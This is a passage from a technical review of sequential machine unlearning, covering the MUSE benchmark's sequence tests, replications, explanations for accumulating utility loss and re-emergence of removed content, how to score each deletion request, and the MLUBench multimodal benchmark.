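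How to interpret those zeros also depends on the size of the forget set in the main test. If it was 0.8 million tokens, as most of the paper indicates, plain GA and NPO already had zero utility at the smallest size, so only the four regularized methods could show a decline as the set grew. If it was 3.3 million, the zeros are the scores at the largest size.

The amount of retain data is another possible cause. MUSE sets aside 1.6 million tokens of news for the regularizers, separate from the articles it uses to measure utility. That is twice the size of the smallest forget set but half the size of the largest. Lee and colleagues do not mention enlarging this portion along with the forget set. If they did not, the ratio of forget data to retain data rose as the forget set grew.

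Small differences between neighboring points may also be noise. The paper gives confidence intervals for its single-run results but not for the two graphs. For NPO with a KL regularizer, the 95% interval for utility on News runs from 39.8 to 51.1. Every point on a curve presumably uses the same questions, so comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than that interval suggests, but a score difference of two or three would still mean little.

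### What a graph of utility leaves out

MUSE's definitions allow any of its scores to be tracked across requests, but Lee and colleagues tracked only utility. The sequence test therefore does not show whether the first fold is still forgotten after the fourth request, or whether privacy leakage grows over the sequence.

Measuring utility alone can also favor a method that forgets nothing. MUSE's single-run tests include *task vectors*. This method trains the model further on the forget set, records how its parameters change, and then shifts the original model's parameters in the opposite direction. On News, it left utility at 55.8 and knowledge memorization at 66.2, both slightly higher than before unlearning. The size and sequence tests did not include task vectors, but a method with similar results could keep utility nearly flat and appear highly sustainable.

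A complete test would also need more reference models. The paper describes one retrained model for News. It was trained only on the retain set, so it is the right reference only after the fourth request. Under the cumulative standard, measuring forgetting or leakage at every step would require four retrained models, one for each request.

The four requests are also a narrow sample. They are equal in size and come from the same source, so the test cannot show what happens when a small request follows a large one or when the subject changes. The retained articles also closely resemble the ones to be forgotten. *BLADE* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method and runs both of MUSE's tests, measured the overlap in wording between forget and retain sets. On a scale where 1 means identical word-frequency profiles, News scored 0.957, Books 0.391 and TOFU's 1% split 0.172. *BLADE* attributes the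 low scores of all methods on News to the model representing such similar texts in overlapping ways, which makes it hard to remove one without harming the other. If this assumption is right, MUSE measures utility where unlearning does the most damage, and its curves may overstate the loss on unrelated tasks.

### A replication in which utility held

Klochkov (2025), in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, repeated the sequence test with two methods. One was NPO with a KL regularizer. The other was Klochkov's own *mean teacher* method, which holds the model close to a reference copy, the teacher, and lets the teacher follow slowly. Leaving out momentum, each update has two steps:

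$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla\big[\alpha L_{\text{forget}}(\theta_{t-1}) + D(\theta_{t-1}, \theta'_{t-1})\big],$$

$$\theta'_t = (1-\eta\kappa)\,\theta'_{t-1} + \eta\kappa\,\theta_t.$$

Here $\theta$ is the model, $\theta'$ is the teacher, and $D$ penalizes differences between their predictions. With Klochkov's settings, the teacher moves 0.5% of the way toward the model at each update. The forget loss for each token is $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Its effect is strongest when the model is nearly certain of the memorized token and weakens as $p$ falls.

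Klochkov replaced MUSE's retain articles with OpenWebText, a much larger and more general collection of web pages, and drew a fresh batch from it at every update. The original paper does not specify when to stop each sequential request, so Klochkov ran each method on every fold for as many updates as it needed on the whole News set. That was 200 updates for NPO and 400 for the mean teacher, or about 8 and 16 passes over each fold. Both methods preserved utility well over all four requests, which Klochkov attributes to the larger regularization set.

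The NPO result is the more important of the two, because MUSE had reported falling utility for NPO with a KL regularizer. It shows that even a method from 2024 can handle four requests of this kind without ruining the model. It is less certain that the web text explains the result, because Klochkov changed other settings at the same time. The forget loss had a weight of only 0.05 in the NPO runs too. The learning rate also stayed at a tenth of its full value for the first 100 updates and climbed to the full value over the next 100, so an NPO run of 200 updates was all warm-up. If the schedule restarted with each request, the 200 updates amounted to about 65 at the full rate. Showing that the web text made the difference would require repeating the runs with the same settings and MUSE's own retain articles.

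Preserved utility is also weak evidence of how much the methods removed. Klochkov's sequence results cover only utility, as MUSE's do, but the single-run results on News include more measurements, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, which tests general knowledge. The table gives the single-run results in percent.

| Model | Verbatim memorization | Knowledge memorization | Privacy leakage | Utility | MMLU |
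|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | 64.2 | −99.8 | 55.2 | 40.0 |
| NPO with KL on web text | 0.0 | 51.1 | 89.0 | 50.1 | 39.1 |
| Mean teacher | 8.4 | 40.0 | −6.9 | 50.8 | 31.0 |
| Mean teacher, longer run | 8.5 | 24.8 | 25.0 | 51.3 | 19.5 |

NPO kept both utility and MMLU but could still answer many questions about the forgotten articles. The retrained model scores 33.1 on these questions. NPO also over-unlearned the articles' exact text so strongly that an attacker could easily identify the articles. The mean teacher removed more knowledge and its utility score hardly fell, but its MMLU score dropped from 40.0 to 31.0, and to 19.5 in the longer run, below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions.

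Klochkov then fine-tuned an unlearned mean-teacher model on general instruction data unrelated to the news articles. Its MMLU score recovered from 33.2 to 40.8, and knowledge memorization of the forget set rose from 40.2 to 58.1. The method had evidently weakened the model's general ability to answer questions, which accounted for much of the apparent forgetting. MUSE's utility score did not reflect this damage in a single run, so a flat utility curve over four requests does not rule out similar damage.

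The replication therefore narrows MUSE's conclusion without overturning it. Lee and colleagues showed that GA and NPO reduced the model's utility under one set of training conditions, with a limited number of similar articles to help preserve it, but not that these methods must fail at sequential requests. Klochkov also did not show that either method can process four requests and leave a model close to the retrained one, which would require low leakage and accurate forgetting on every fold as well as good utility.

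### Papers that stop at four criteria

Many researchers who use MUSE leave out its size and sequence tests. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) uses MUSE's first four criteria on News and leaves the other two, which it calls more challenging, for future research. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) also focuses on the first four, and *Unilogit* lists only those four in its description of the evaluation.

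These examples do not show how often papers run the tests. In April 2025, Klochkov checked 45 papers that cited MUSE and found only four that both introduced a method and tested it on News. Few papers could therefore have run the tests by then, and the count does not show how many of the four did.

The released software may be part of the reason. Lee and colleagues' evaluation script has options for verbatim memorization, knowledge memorization, privacy leakage and utility, and their public leaderboard takes the script's output. Anyone who wants to plot results against forget-set size or the number of sequential requests has to produce the series of models and assemble the results separately. Computing time is a weaker explanation. At the speeds reported for MUSE, the slowest method, NPO with a KL regularizer, would take about 75 minutes on eight A40 graphics processors to make ten passes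 over each of the four folds.

Some later papers run both tests. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that its method preserves utility better than the baselines as the forget set grows and as requests accumulate. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) addresses models whose forecasts about a past date use information from after that date. It adds a measurement that MUSE lacks, question-answering on the original forget set, to check whether later removals undo the first.

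*BLADE* provides the clearest evidence that results from a single run poorly predict results over a sequence. On the standard News test, its method came second to a rival called PDU, so a developer choosing between the two on those scores would have picked PDU. But PDU's combined score fell to 0.005 when the forget set was four times larger, and in the sequence test it fell from 0.58 to 0.02 after two steps. *BLADE* reports better results for its own method on both tests. Researchers have an interest in showing that their own method does better, and PDU might improve with settings chosen for a sequence.

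## Why can several small removals do more harm than one large one?

The simplest explanation is that each unlearning run reduces the model's utility and the losses add up. Lu and colleagues warn that errors too small to matter in one round can accumulate over several. If each request removes 3% of the remaining utility, a model keeps $0.97^{20}$, or about 54%, of its original utility after 20 requests. With confidence intervals as wide as those in MUSE, a test with a single request could easily miss a 3% loss.

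*On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (2024) reports such losses on material outside the removal requests. The requests covered ScienceQA questions, and the tests used two other question sets, CommonsenseQA and OpenbookQA. Under preference optimization and a second-order variant of it, accuracy declined slowly, but by the fourth request it had dropped 20% on CommonsenseQA and 30% on OpenbookQA. Under two other methods, it dropped sharply at the first request.

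If utility losses add up across runs, whether several small removals do more harm than one large one depends on how the loss per run grows with the number of items removed. Let $c(n)$ be the utility lost in a run that removes $n$ items. Removing them in $k$ equal portions loses $k\,c(n/k)$, while removing them together loses $c(n)$. These are equal if the loss is proportional to size, so adding up losses does not by itself make splitting worse. If every run loses 3 points whatever its size, five runs lose 15 points and one loses 3, so splitting is worse. If the loss grows faster than in proportion to size, splitting is better.

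In the experiment by Jang and colleagues, damage rose steeply with the number of passages forgotten at once. Forgetting 32 or fewer hardly changed the models' average score on nine benchmarks, while forgetting 128 damaged models of every size. Four successive runs of 32 therefore did almost no damage.

The simple account also implies that later requests reduce utility no more than earlier ones. If each request removes 3% of the remaining utility, the first takes 3 points from a score of 100 and the twentieth takes 1.7. If the loss per request rises instead, the earlier removals may have made the later ones more damaging. But the later requests may also be inherently harder, or the utility measure may exaggerate late losses.

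### A loss that grows with each request

In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (ICML 2025), Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues found that utility losses rose over successive requests. They made Phi-1.5 forget 20 of TOFU's invented authors in five requests of four authors each. Under NPO with a retain term, utility fell from 0.524 to 0.482, 0.447, 0.381, 0.309 and finally 0.184. The table shows the utility lost at each request for several methods, including the paper's own method, ALKN.

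| Method | Request 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Final utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA with retain term | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.093 | 0.124 | 0.144 | 0.081 |
| NPO with retain term | 0.041 | 0.035 | 0.066 | 0.073 | 0.125 | 0.184 |
| NPO with KL | 0.051 | 0.026 | 0.051 | 0.061 | 0.056 | 0.279 |
| Task vectors | 0.041 | 0.025 | 0.071 | 0.061 | 0.029 | 0.296 |
| Direct preference optimization with retain term | 0.019 | 0.061 | 0.083 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.336 |
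| ALKN | 0.011 | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.453 |

NPO with a retain term lost 8% of its remaining utility at the first request and 40% at the fifth. If it had lost 8% each time, its utility would have ended at about 0.35. The loss grew even though Wuerkaixi and colleagues halved the learning rate after every request, so that the fifth run used a sixteenth of the original rate. They lowered the rate because most of the older methods easily over-unlearned by the second or third request when it was constant.

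Part of the rise may come from TOFU's harmonic mean, which falls faster and faster as one score approaches zero. Suppose eight scores stay at 0.6 while a ninth falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in steps of 0.1. The first step lowers the harmonic mean by 0.02, and the last lowers it by 0.11. Plotting the scores separately would show how much of the acceleration is in the scores themselves rather than a result of averaging them.

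The increase also did not occur with every method. Direct preference optimization lost most of its utility at the second and third requests and almost none at the fifth. The paper gives one figure for each method and request and does not report variation across repeated runs or different orders, so the last four authors may simply have been harder to remove without losing utility.

### Accumulative decline and cascading degradation

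Wuerkaixi and colleagues attribute the damage to two processes. In *accumulative decline*, each request separately reduces the model's utility. In *cascading degradation*, the requests interact. Removing the first authors also weakens the model's memory of later ones, because their entries have similar form and content. When the request to remove those later authors arrives, the developer applies the usual unlearning strength to data the model has already partly forgotten. This over-unlearning reduces utility further.

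They first tested whether the partial forgetting occurs by measuring, before each request, the probability the model gave the answers it was about to unlearn. That probability had fallen well below its original value, even though no earlier request had covered those answers.

They then compared sequential runs with independent ones, which start from the original model. They tuned the learning rates so that both kinds of run reached a similar ROUGE score on each portion of the forget set. The sequential runs lost more utility, and the difference grew with successive requests. Since both kinds of run removed the same portions and reached similar measured forgetting, the difference probably comes from the starting model, which is good evidence that earlier removals can make later ones more harmful.

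It is weaker evidence that over-unlearning causes the extra harm. If both models finish with the same ROUGE score, neither has forgotten more by that measure. The sequential model may still have over-unlearned in a way that ROUGE doesn't measure, for example by lowering the probability of answers it had already stopped giving. Or a damaged model may lose more utility in reaching the same level of forgetting.

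If the cascading account is right, successive requests should also do less damage when they are unrelated. To test this, Wuerkaixi and colleagues alternated removals of MUSE's news articles with removals of Harry Potter books. Removing a Harry Potter book caused a smaller loss after a news request than after another Harry Potter request. The older methods then lost much more at the third request, which returned to news. The researchers attribute this to the first news request, but the model had also been through two removals by then. Separating the two explanations would require a third request on a new subject.

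### What the proof covers

The theoretical support is Proposition 2.1 of the same paper, which concerns a logistic model instead of a language model. The model gives label 1 the probability $\sigma(\langle x,\theta\rangle)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. There are two forget sets of $n$ examples each, with features $x^{(1)}_i$ and $x^{(2)}_i$. Example $i$ in the first set has the same label as example $i$ in the second and resembles it more than any other example does:

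$$\max_{i\neq j}\left|\langle x^{(1)}_j, x^{(2)}_i\rangle\right| < k\,\langle x^{(1)}_i, x^{(2)}_i\rangle.$$

The proof assumes that the unmatched pairs have too little in common to outweigh the matched one. Gradient ascent on the second set then changes the parameters in steps of

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\sum_i (2y_i-1)(1-p_i)\,x^{(2)}_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label $y_i$. The factor $1-p_i$ produces the effect. When the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the factor is 0.05. If removing the first set has lowered that probability to 0.80, the factor is 0.20, and the first step on the second set is four times as large.

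After $T$ steps on the second set, the proposition states that

$$\|\Delta\theta_{\text{seq}}\|_{X^\top X} > \|\Delta\theta_{\text{ind}}\|_{X^\top X} + T\,C\sqrt{n}.$$

The left side is the change that these steps cause when the model has already unlearned the first set. The right side is the change they cause in an untouched model, plus a term in which $C$ is a positive constant that depends on the data. The norm measures each change by its effect on the model's raw scores for the examples, before $\sigma$ turns them into probabilities. A corollary extends the result to any number of earlier requests if at least one is correlated with the current one.

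This result concerns the size of the change, not utility. Wuerkaixi and colleagues say only that larger changes may worsen the loss of utility in a language model. The proof also has no retain term and uses plain gradient steps. Their experiments use Adam, an optimizer that rescales its steps, so a larger gradient does not necessarily produce a larger change.

The proposition also assumes that both runs take the same number of steps. If the developer stopped both runs at the same level of forgetting, the partly forgotten data would need a smaller change, because its scores start closer to the target. The proposition therefore supports cascading degradation when unlearning strength is fixed, but it cannot explain the extra damage in the matched-forgetting experiment.

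The stopping rule may also help explain why Jang and colleagues found so little harm. They unlearned each chunk only until it reached a forgetting threshold, and later chunks reached it much faster than the first because they were already partly forgotten. A fixed number of steps would have over-unlearned those later chunks. However, their sequence had only four chunks. *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* (2024) ran Jang and colleagues' method on ten successive batches and shows an example of badly degraded text from the resulting model.

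### How ALKN tries to limit the damage

ALKN builds on task vectors, so it first trains further on the forget set and then reverses the change. Its first addition is a soft label, which reduces training on text that the model has partly forgotten. Each token receives the weight

$$\tilde y = \sigma\big(s(p-1)\big),$$

where $p$ is the token's probability before the current request and $s$ is 10. A perfectly remembered token has a weight of 0.5. At a probability of 0.5, the weight is only 0.007, about 75 times smaller.

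The second addition is a mask that limits which parameters training can change, from all of them at the start of each run to 30% at the end. The mask favors parameters for which removal and retention pull in the same direction, and avoids those that earlier requests changed heavily. The third addition is a lower learning rate for any heavily changed parameters that the mask leaves open. The soft label addresses cascading degradation, the mask addresses accumulative decline, and the lower rate is meant to keep the model from unlearning the same features twice.

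ALKN ended with a utility of 0.453, far above the 0.184 of NPO with a retain term, while their forget-set ROUGE scores were close, at 0.331 and 0.323. ALKN kept about 87% of the original utility, a total loss of 0.070, although the paper's text gives the loss as below 0.06.

Removing ALKN's three additions one at a time lowered final utility to 0.335 without the soft labels, 0.377 without the lower learning rate and 0.389 without the mask. The version without soft labels also forgot more than necessary, with a ROUGE score of 0.234 when the paper treats about 0.35 as sufficient. This is more direct evidence for over-unlearning than the comparison with independent runs, because weakening unlearning on partly forgotten data reduced both excess forgetting and utility loss.

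TOFU's forget-quality test gives a different ranking. After the fifth request, the full method scored 0.011, below the usual pass mark of 0.05, while the version without soft labels scored 0.57. The soft labels preserved utility, but by this test they left the model less similar to a retrained one.

### One run against several

Wuerkaixi and colleagues also compared sequential removal with joint removal on TOFU. For each request, they unlearned all the data requested so far in a joint run, with learning rates tuned to give similar ROUGE scores. Utility declined mildly as the joint forget set grew, but much more steeply with sequential removal, even though both methods covered the same authors.

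Image generators show a similar difference. Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, removed 12 artistic styles or 12 kinds of object from a version of Stable Diffusion, one at a time. They measured how well the model could still draw 12 other styles and 8 other objects. The two methods they tested worked well on the first request. After a handful of requests, the model still avoided the removed concepts but had lost much of its ability to draw the others. Removing all the requested concepts together from the original model preserved that ability better, though training took longer as requests accumulated.

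*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller difference with its own method, JensUn++. The study removed four topics from each of three language models: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. JensUn++ trains the model to refuse questions about 25 facts on each topic and to answer other questions as before. After sequential removal, accuracy on retained facts was 1 to 3 points below its original level. After joint removal, it ranged from 1.8 points below to 0.6 above. Joint removal was slightly less complete, leaving up to 10% of the target facts recoverable, compared with about 3% after sequential removal.

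So a sequence of four requests need not ruin a model. Part of the reason may be that the four topics have little in common, while TOFU's fictitious authors all follow one template. JensUn++ also trains on examples that distinguish facts to forget from related facts to keep. The method mattered too. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, sequential removal reduced accuracy on retained facts from 53.2% to 43.3% with NPO and to 51.6% with JensUn++.

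Most of the damage was to knowledge close to the removed topics, so it showed up little on MMLU, a broad exam. The same Llama model scored 58.0% on MMLU before unlearning and between 57.2% and 58.9% after the fourth request, depending on the method. On the facts nearest to the forget set, such as the date of the Challenger shuttle's first flight, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 38.7% with JensUn++ and to 17.3% with gradient difference.

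### Drift away from the original model

*Parameter drift* is the distance between the current model's parameters and the original ones. Lee, Mai and colleagues found that it grew rapidly in sequential runs but stayed nearly constant in joint runs as the number of concepts increased. Drift in a joint run was about as large as in an independent run that removed a single concept. In these tests, most of a run's drift occurred regardless of how many concepts it removed, so splitting a removal into several runs increased the total drift.

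They explain the link between drift and utility with a standard approximation. If $L$ is the loss on material that the model should keep, $d$ is the drift, and $g$ and $H$ are the gradient and curvature of $L$ at the original parameters, then approximately

$$|\Delta L| \le \|g\|\,d + \tfrac{1}{2}\|H\|\,d^2.$$

A well-trained model has a small $g$, so the squared term can become the larger one as drift grows. If five requests each move the model the same distance in the same direction, $d^2$ grows as 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, and the fifth request adds nine times as much as the first. If the five moves are at right angles to each other, $d^2$ grows as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and every request adds the same amount. Losses can therefore rise without over-unlearning when successive requests move the model in the same direction.

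The formula gives only an upper limit on the loss, so a large drift does not have to cause a large loss. Better evidence comes from experiments that changed the drift. Lee, Mai and colleagues reduced it by penalizing the size of each update, training only the most relevant parameters, or merging models that had each unlearned one concept. These changes improved the model's ability to draw unrelated concepts, but helped less with related ones, such as other styles after the removal of a style. Forcing each update to avoid the directions that represent similar concepts substantially improved the model's ability to draw related concepts, so the direction of the drift matters as well as its size.

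Drift alone does not explain the Phi-1.5 results. The learning rate halved after each request, so later updates should have moved the model less. If the distance moved is proportional to the learning rate, the squared term predicts that losses shrink from the third request onward, but NPO's losses with a retain term grew.

### Overlapping requests and shared words

Xu and colleagues point to words that many requests share. If two records begin "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob", unlearning both in full lowers the probability of "My name is" twice. After many similar requests, the model may no longer be able to use common phrases that nobody wanted removed.

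The supporting calculation assumes an ideal case in which $n$ similar passages have nearly the same gradient $g$, so their gradients point the same way and sum to about $n\,g$. Xu and colleagues present their curve showing the probabilities of shared words falling as an estimate based on this reasoning, so it does not establish how often the probabilities of common words collapse in a real model.

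An experiment with FIT, an unlearning method that filters out passages that largely repeat earlier requests, provides some indirect support. After 300 deletion requests to Llama-3-8B, the utility score was 0.71 with the filter and 0.63 without it, on a scale where 1 means a match with the retrained model. These are means of five runs, with spreads of 0.05 and 0.06, so the effect is modest. The filter also reduces the amount of text to unlearn, so part of the benefit may come from less training.

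Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*, give a more general theory of overlap. For a linear model with squared error, they write the effect of request $t$ as

$$\theta_t = A_t\theta_{t-1} - c_t, \qquad A_t = I + M^F_t - \lambda M^R_t.$$

Here $M^F_t$ and $M^R_t$ depend on the features of the forget and retain data, $\lambda$ is the weight of the retain term, and $c_t$ depends on the labels. Suppose all requests share some directions in which the forget term exceeds the weighted retain term by at least $\rho$. Multiplying the matrices for $m$ successive requests stretches any vector in those directions by a factor of at least $(1+\rho)^m$. With $\rho=0.1$, this factor is 1.6 after five requests and 6.7 after 20.

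The theorem describes this stretching, not the path of the parameters, because the terms $c_t$ can cancel the growth. Shi and colleagues argue that training must limit the growth by restricting later updates or partly reversing earlier ones. In their tests on image classifiers, later requests were indeed less effective. This is the opposite of cascading degradation, in which later requests remove too much. Shi and colleagues define the problem for models whose utility stays stable, whereas Wuerkaixi and colleagues studied models that were losing utility, so the two failures may occur under different conditions.

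The explanation for why five runs are worse than one must involve something that changes when a new run begins, because neither kind of overlap explains it alone. A joint run also lowers the probability of shared words, and the stretching factor in the linear model depends on the number of gradient steps, whether they belong to one request or five.

One possible cause is the choice of reference model, which affects the strength of NPO's updates. Suppose earlier requests have reduced an answer's probability to a thousandth of its original value. With the original model as reference and $\beta=0.1$, NPO's updates start at 67% of the strength of gradient ascent. If the developer uses the latest model as the reference, they start at 100%. A KL regularizer has a similar weakness if its reference changes with every request, because it then preserves the behavior of an already damaged model. Both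 effects follow from the formulas, but we won't know how much of the observed damage they cause until someone varies only the reference model.

### Separating amount from repetition

An experiment has to rule out several other explanations to show that repetition itself causes harm. The table lists five controls and how each would apply to TOFU's 400-pair forget set, split into five portions of 80.

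| Control | How to apply it | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Joint removal | Remove all 400 pairs in one run from the original model | The total amount removed caused the damage |
| Matched forgetting | Bring both final models to the same scores on all 400 pairs | One route removed more than the other |
| Matched updates | Give each route about 63 updates at the same learning rate | One route involved more training |
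| Shuffled order | Run the five portions in several orders | The later portions were harder to remove |
| Several seeds | Repeat with new starting models and new unlearning runs | The difference was due to chance |

An experiment comparing one large removal with several small ones usually can't match both the forgetting and the updates, because equal training seldom produces equal forgetting, and equalizing the forgetting means changing the training. Wuerkaixi and colleagues matched forgetting by tuning the learning rates, so their runs could differ in how far each update moved the model. Matching forgetting would show how much harm each approach does in reaching a given result, whereas matching updates would show what happens under a fixed procedure.

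ROUGE alone is a poor basis for matching, because two models can give equally wrong answers even when one assigns the right answer a much lower probability. Matching on probability as well would help reveal over-unlearning. The scores should also cover all 400 pairs after the last request, because the first portion may be less well forgotten by then than it was after its own run.

Independent runs make it possible to measure the two processes separately. Let $\Delta u_k^{\text{seq}}$ be the utility lost when the model unlearns portion $k$ in the sequence, and $\Delta u_k^{\text{ind}}$ the loss when a fresh copy unlearns only that portion. The extra cost of the sequence is

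$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{5}\left(\Delta u_k^{\text{seq}} - \Delta u_k^{\text{ind}}\right).$$

If the simple additive account is right, $E$ is close to zero. A clearly positive value means that earlier requests made later ones more harmful, though not necessarily through over-unlearning. An ordinary average of the utility scores would be safer here than TOFU's harmonic mean, which can make equal successive losses appear to grow.

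Five of the 120 possible orders are enough to put each portion in each position once. The experimenter can then compare the average harm from the fifth request with that from the first over the same data. If the fifth still does more harm, the reason cannot be that difficult authors came at the end of the sequence.

Repeating the whole design with five separately trained starting models would cover the variation that Lanyon and colleagues found between such models. For one method, the sequential, joint and independent runs would then take about 2,200 updates, roughly as many as two NPO runs on TOFU's 90% forget set combined.

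## Does content removed early stay removed?

Someone who made the first of ten deletion requests needs the removal to hold after the tenth. Each later request changes the same parameters, so results from a test done right after the first removal may no longer describe the model. A graph of utility, like the one from MUSE's sequence test, doesn't show whether the removed content has stayed removed.

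### Three outcomes for an early request

Let $s_{i,k}$ be a score, such as ROUGE, for how much of forget set $F_i$ the model can still reproduce after request $k$. The developer can measure $s_{1,1}$ after the first request, then track how $s_{1,k}$ changes as $k$ grows. The content stays forgotten if the score remains close to the retrained model's. It *re-emerges* if the score rises back toward the original model's. If the score falls well below the retrained model's, later requests have over-unlearned the content. On the 400 TOFU questions discussed earlier, the retrained model scored 0.381 and the original 0.908. A rise to 0.80 would therefore indicate re-emergence and a drop to 0.05 would indicate over-unlearning, and these faults would need opposite remedies.

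Later requests are likely to cause further over-unlearning of earlier content when they share its wording or format, because each new run also lowers the probability of text that has already been removed. In cascading degradation, early requests affect later ones.

The retain regularizer could cause removed content to re-emerge. After request 1, the developer takes $F_1$ out of the retain set, but related material stays in, such as other reports of the same event. Every later run trains on that material again, and a loss built only from the current request and the retain set has no term that suppresses $F_1$. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) indirectly supports this idea, because ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data brought forgotten content back in its experiments. That fine-tuning took place after unlearning had ended, so the effect of retain training within a sequence remains an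 inference.

Updates can also cancel each other. If removing one class lowers a parameter and removing another raises it, the second removal partly undoes the first. *CATA* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) attributes re-emergence to such conflicts. *Trajectory-Guided Forget-Recover Network for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests instead that other parts of the network begin to perform the functions of the parts that unlearning suppressed. Re-emergence here means that removed content returns during the ordinary processing of later requests. It excludes deliberate recovery, which is also sometimes possible.

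### Latest request, average or each one separately

Suppose a developer processes four deletion requests, and the content in each scores 0.05 right after its removal. The fourth run then raises the score for the first request's content back to 0.40.

| After request | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | – | – | – | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – | – | 0.05 |
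| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Testing only the latest request gives 0.05 every time and misses the failure. The average over all requests so far rises only to $(0.40 + 3\times 0.05)/4 = 0.1375$, which looks like slightly weaker forgetting on every request. Only the column for request 1 shows the failure clearly. The average obscures the failure more as the sequence grows. With 20 requests, the same failure would raise the average from 0.05 to about 0.07.

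An unlearned model's average score can also match the retrained model's when every request has failed. If the retrained model scores 0.38 on each of four forget sets, and the unlearned model scores 0.66 on two and 0.10 on the other two, both average 0.38.

Published tests use all of these schemes. *UnAct* (2026) removes five image classes one at a time and pools accuracy over all the classes requested so far. In one of its settings, the pooled accuracy of SSD, a comparison method, was above 50% by the fifth request, whatever the order of the classes. This figure doesn't show whether the model regained accuracy on the early classes or the later removals failed from the start.

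*Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) reports two figures after each round, one for the newly forgotten class and one for all forgotten classes. With requests of equal size, a reader can then work out the average for the older ones:

$$\text{older} = \frac{k\cdot\text{all} - \text{new}}{k-1}.$$

In the example above, this gives 0.17, which is closer to the truth but still far from 0.40. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) directly measures accuracy on data from previous rounds, and its method adds a loss term to keep that data forgotten. Scoring every request separately takes $k(k+1)/2$ measurements for $k$ requests, or 210 for a sequence of 20, but these measurements require no further training.

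### Low scores from a collapsed model

A model can score low on forget data because it has lost that data in particular, or because it can no longer produce anything sensible. *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* reports a clear case of the second. After 48 deletions from Stable Diffusion, the NegGrad method had the lowest similarity to the deleted images of any method, down from 0.65 before unlearning to 0.02. But its image-quality score had also dropped, from 0.81 to 0.19. The paper counts a deletion as successful only if none of 16 generated images is a memorized copy and their average quality is at least 0.35. By that standard, NegGrad's success rate was zero.

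Less extreme damage can mislead in the same way. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), SimNPO's forget score rose from 0.556 to a perfect 1.000 over four successive requests on MUSE's news articles, while its score for retained knowledge fell by 37%. Adding a regularizer kept retained knowledge nearly constant, but the forget score then fell from 0.839 to 0.604. Judged on forgetting alone, SimNPO without the regularizer improved with every or nearly every request, even though it damaged retained knowledge more than the regularized version did.

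Collapse can even look like re-emergence. Lin and colleagues removed five ImageNet classes, one at a time, from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Under an older method called LIP, accuracy on the first class fell from 64% before unlearning to zero, then later rose to 74%. By then the model's accuracy over all 1,000 classes was 0.09%. One class in a thousand at 74% contributes 0.074 percentage points, so most of the model's remaining correct answers were for that class. The broken model was probably giving that label to a great many images.

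A forget score should therefore be read alongside a utility score. When utility is near zero, the forget score reveals little about what the model has forgotten. Collapse also does not prove erasure, as *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) argues.

### MLUBench and the fall from 0.38 to 0.01

Li, Chi and colleagues (2026) built *MLUBench*, a benchmark of repeated unlearning for multimodal models, which take images as well as text. It covers 127 well-known entities in 9 classes, including animals, buildings, films and people, with 5,105 images and 15,414 question-and-answer pairs. They kept only questions that two versions of the model LLaVA already answered correctly. They split the entities into four tasks, A to D, each with its own forget set and retain set. Task A, for example, removes 15 animals, the Moon and four planets, and keeps 12 plants. After each task, they tested the model again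 on every earlier task and scored each one separately.

The main finding is that, with gradient ascent on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, forget quality on task A fell from 0.38 after that task to 0.01 after task D. The drop suggests at first that the removed content re-emerged, since high forget quality is supposed to mean good forgetting.

However, MLUBench doesn't measure forget quality with a p-value, as TOFU does. The models learned about these entities in their original training, so retraining a model for comparison would take far too much compute. Li and colleagues instead had GPT-4o rate each answer from 0 to 2 and divided the total by the maximum. A clean refusal earns 2, a reply that leaks some facts or contains some gibberish earns 1, and a correct answer or complete nonsense earns 0. A fall toward zero can therefore mean either that the model still remembers the entities or that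 it now produces nonsense.

Other measurements in the paper help distinguish the two. The table gives them for gradient ascent and for refusal training, which teaches the model to decline questions about the forget set.

| Measurement | After A | After B | After C | After D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent: forget quality on A | 0.380 | 0.195 | 0.035 | 0.010 |
| Gradient ascent: correct answers on A's retain set | 0.120 | 0.020 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
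| Gradient ascent: TruthfulQA, a general test | 0.437 | 0.125 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Refusal training: forget quality on A | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Refusal training: correct answers on A's retain set | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

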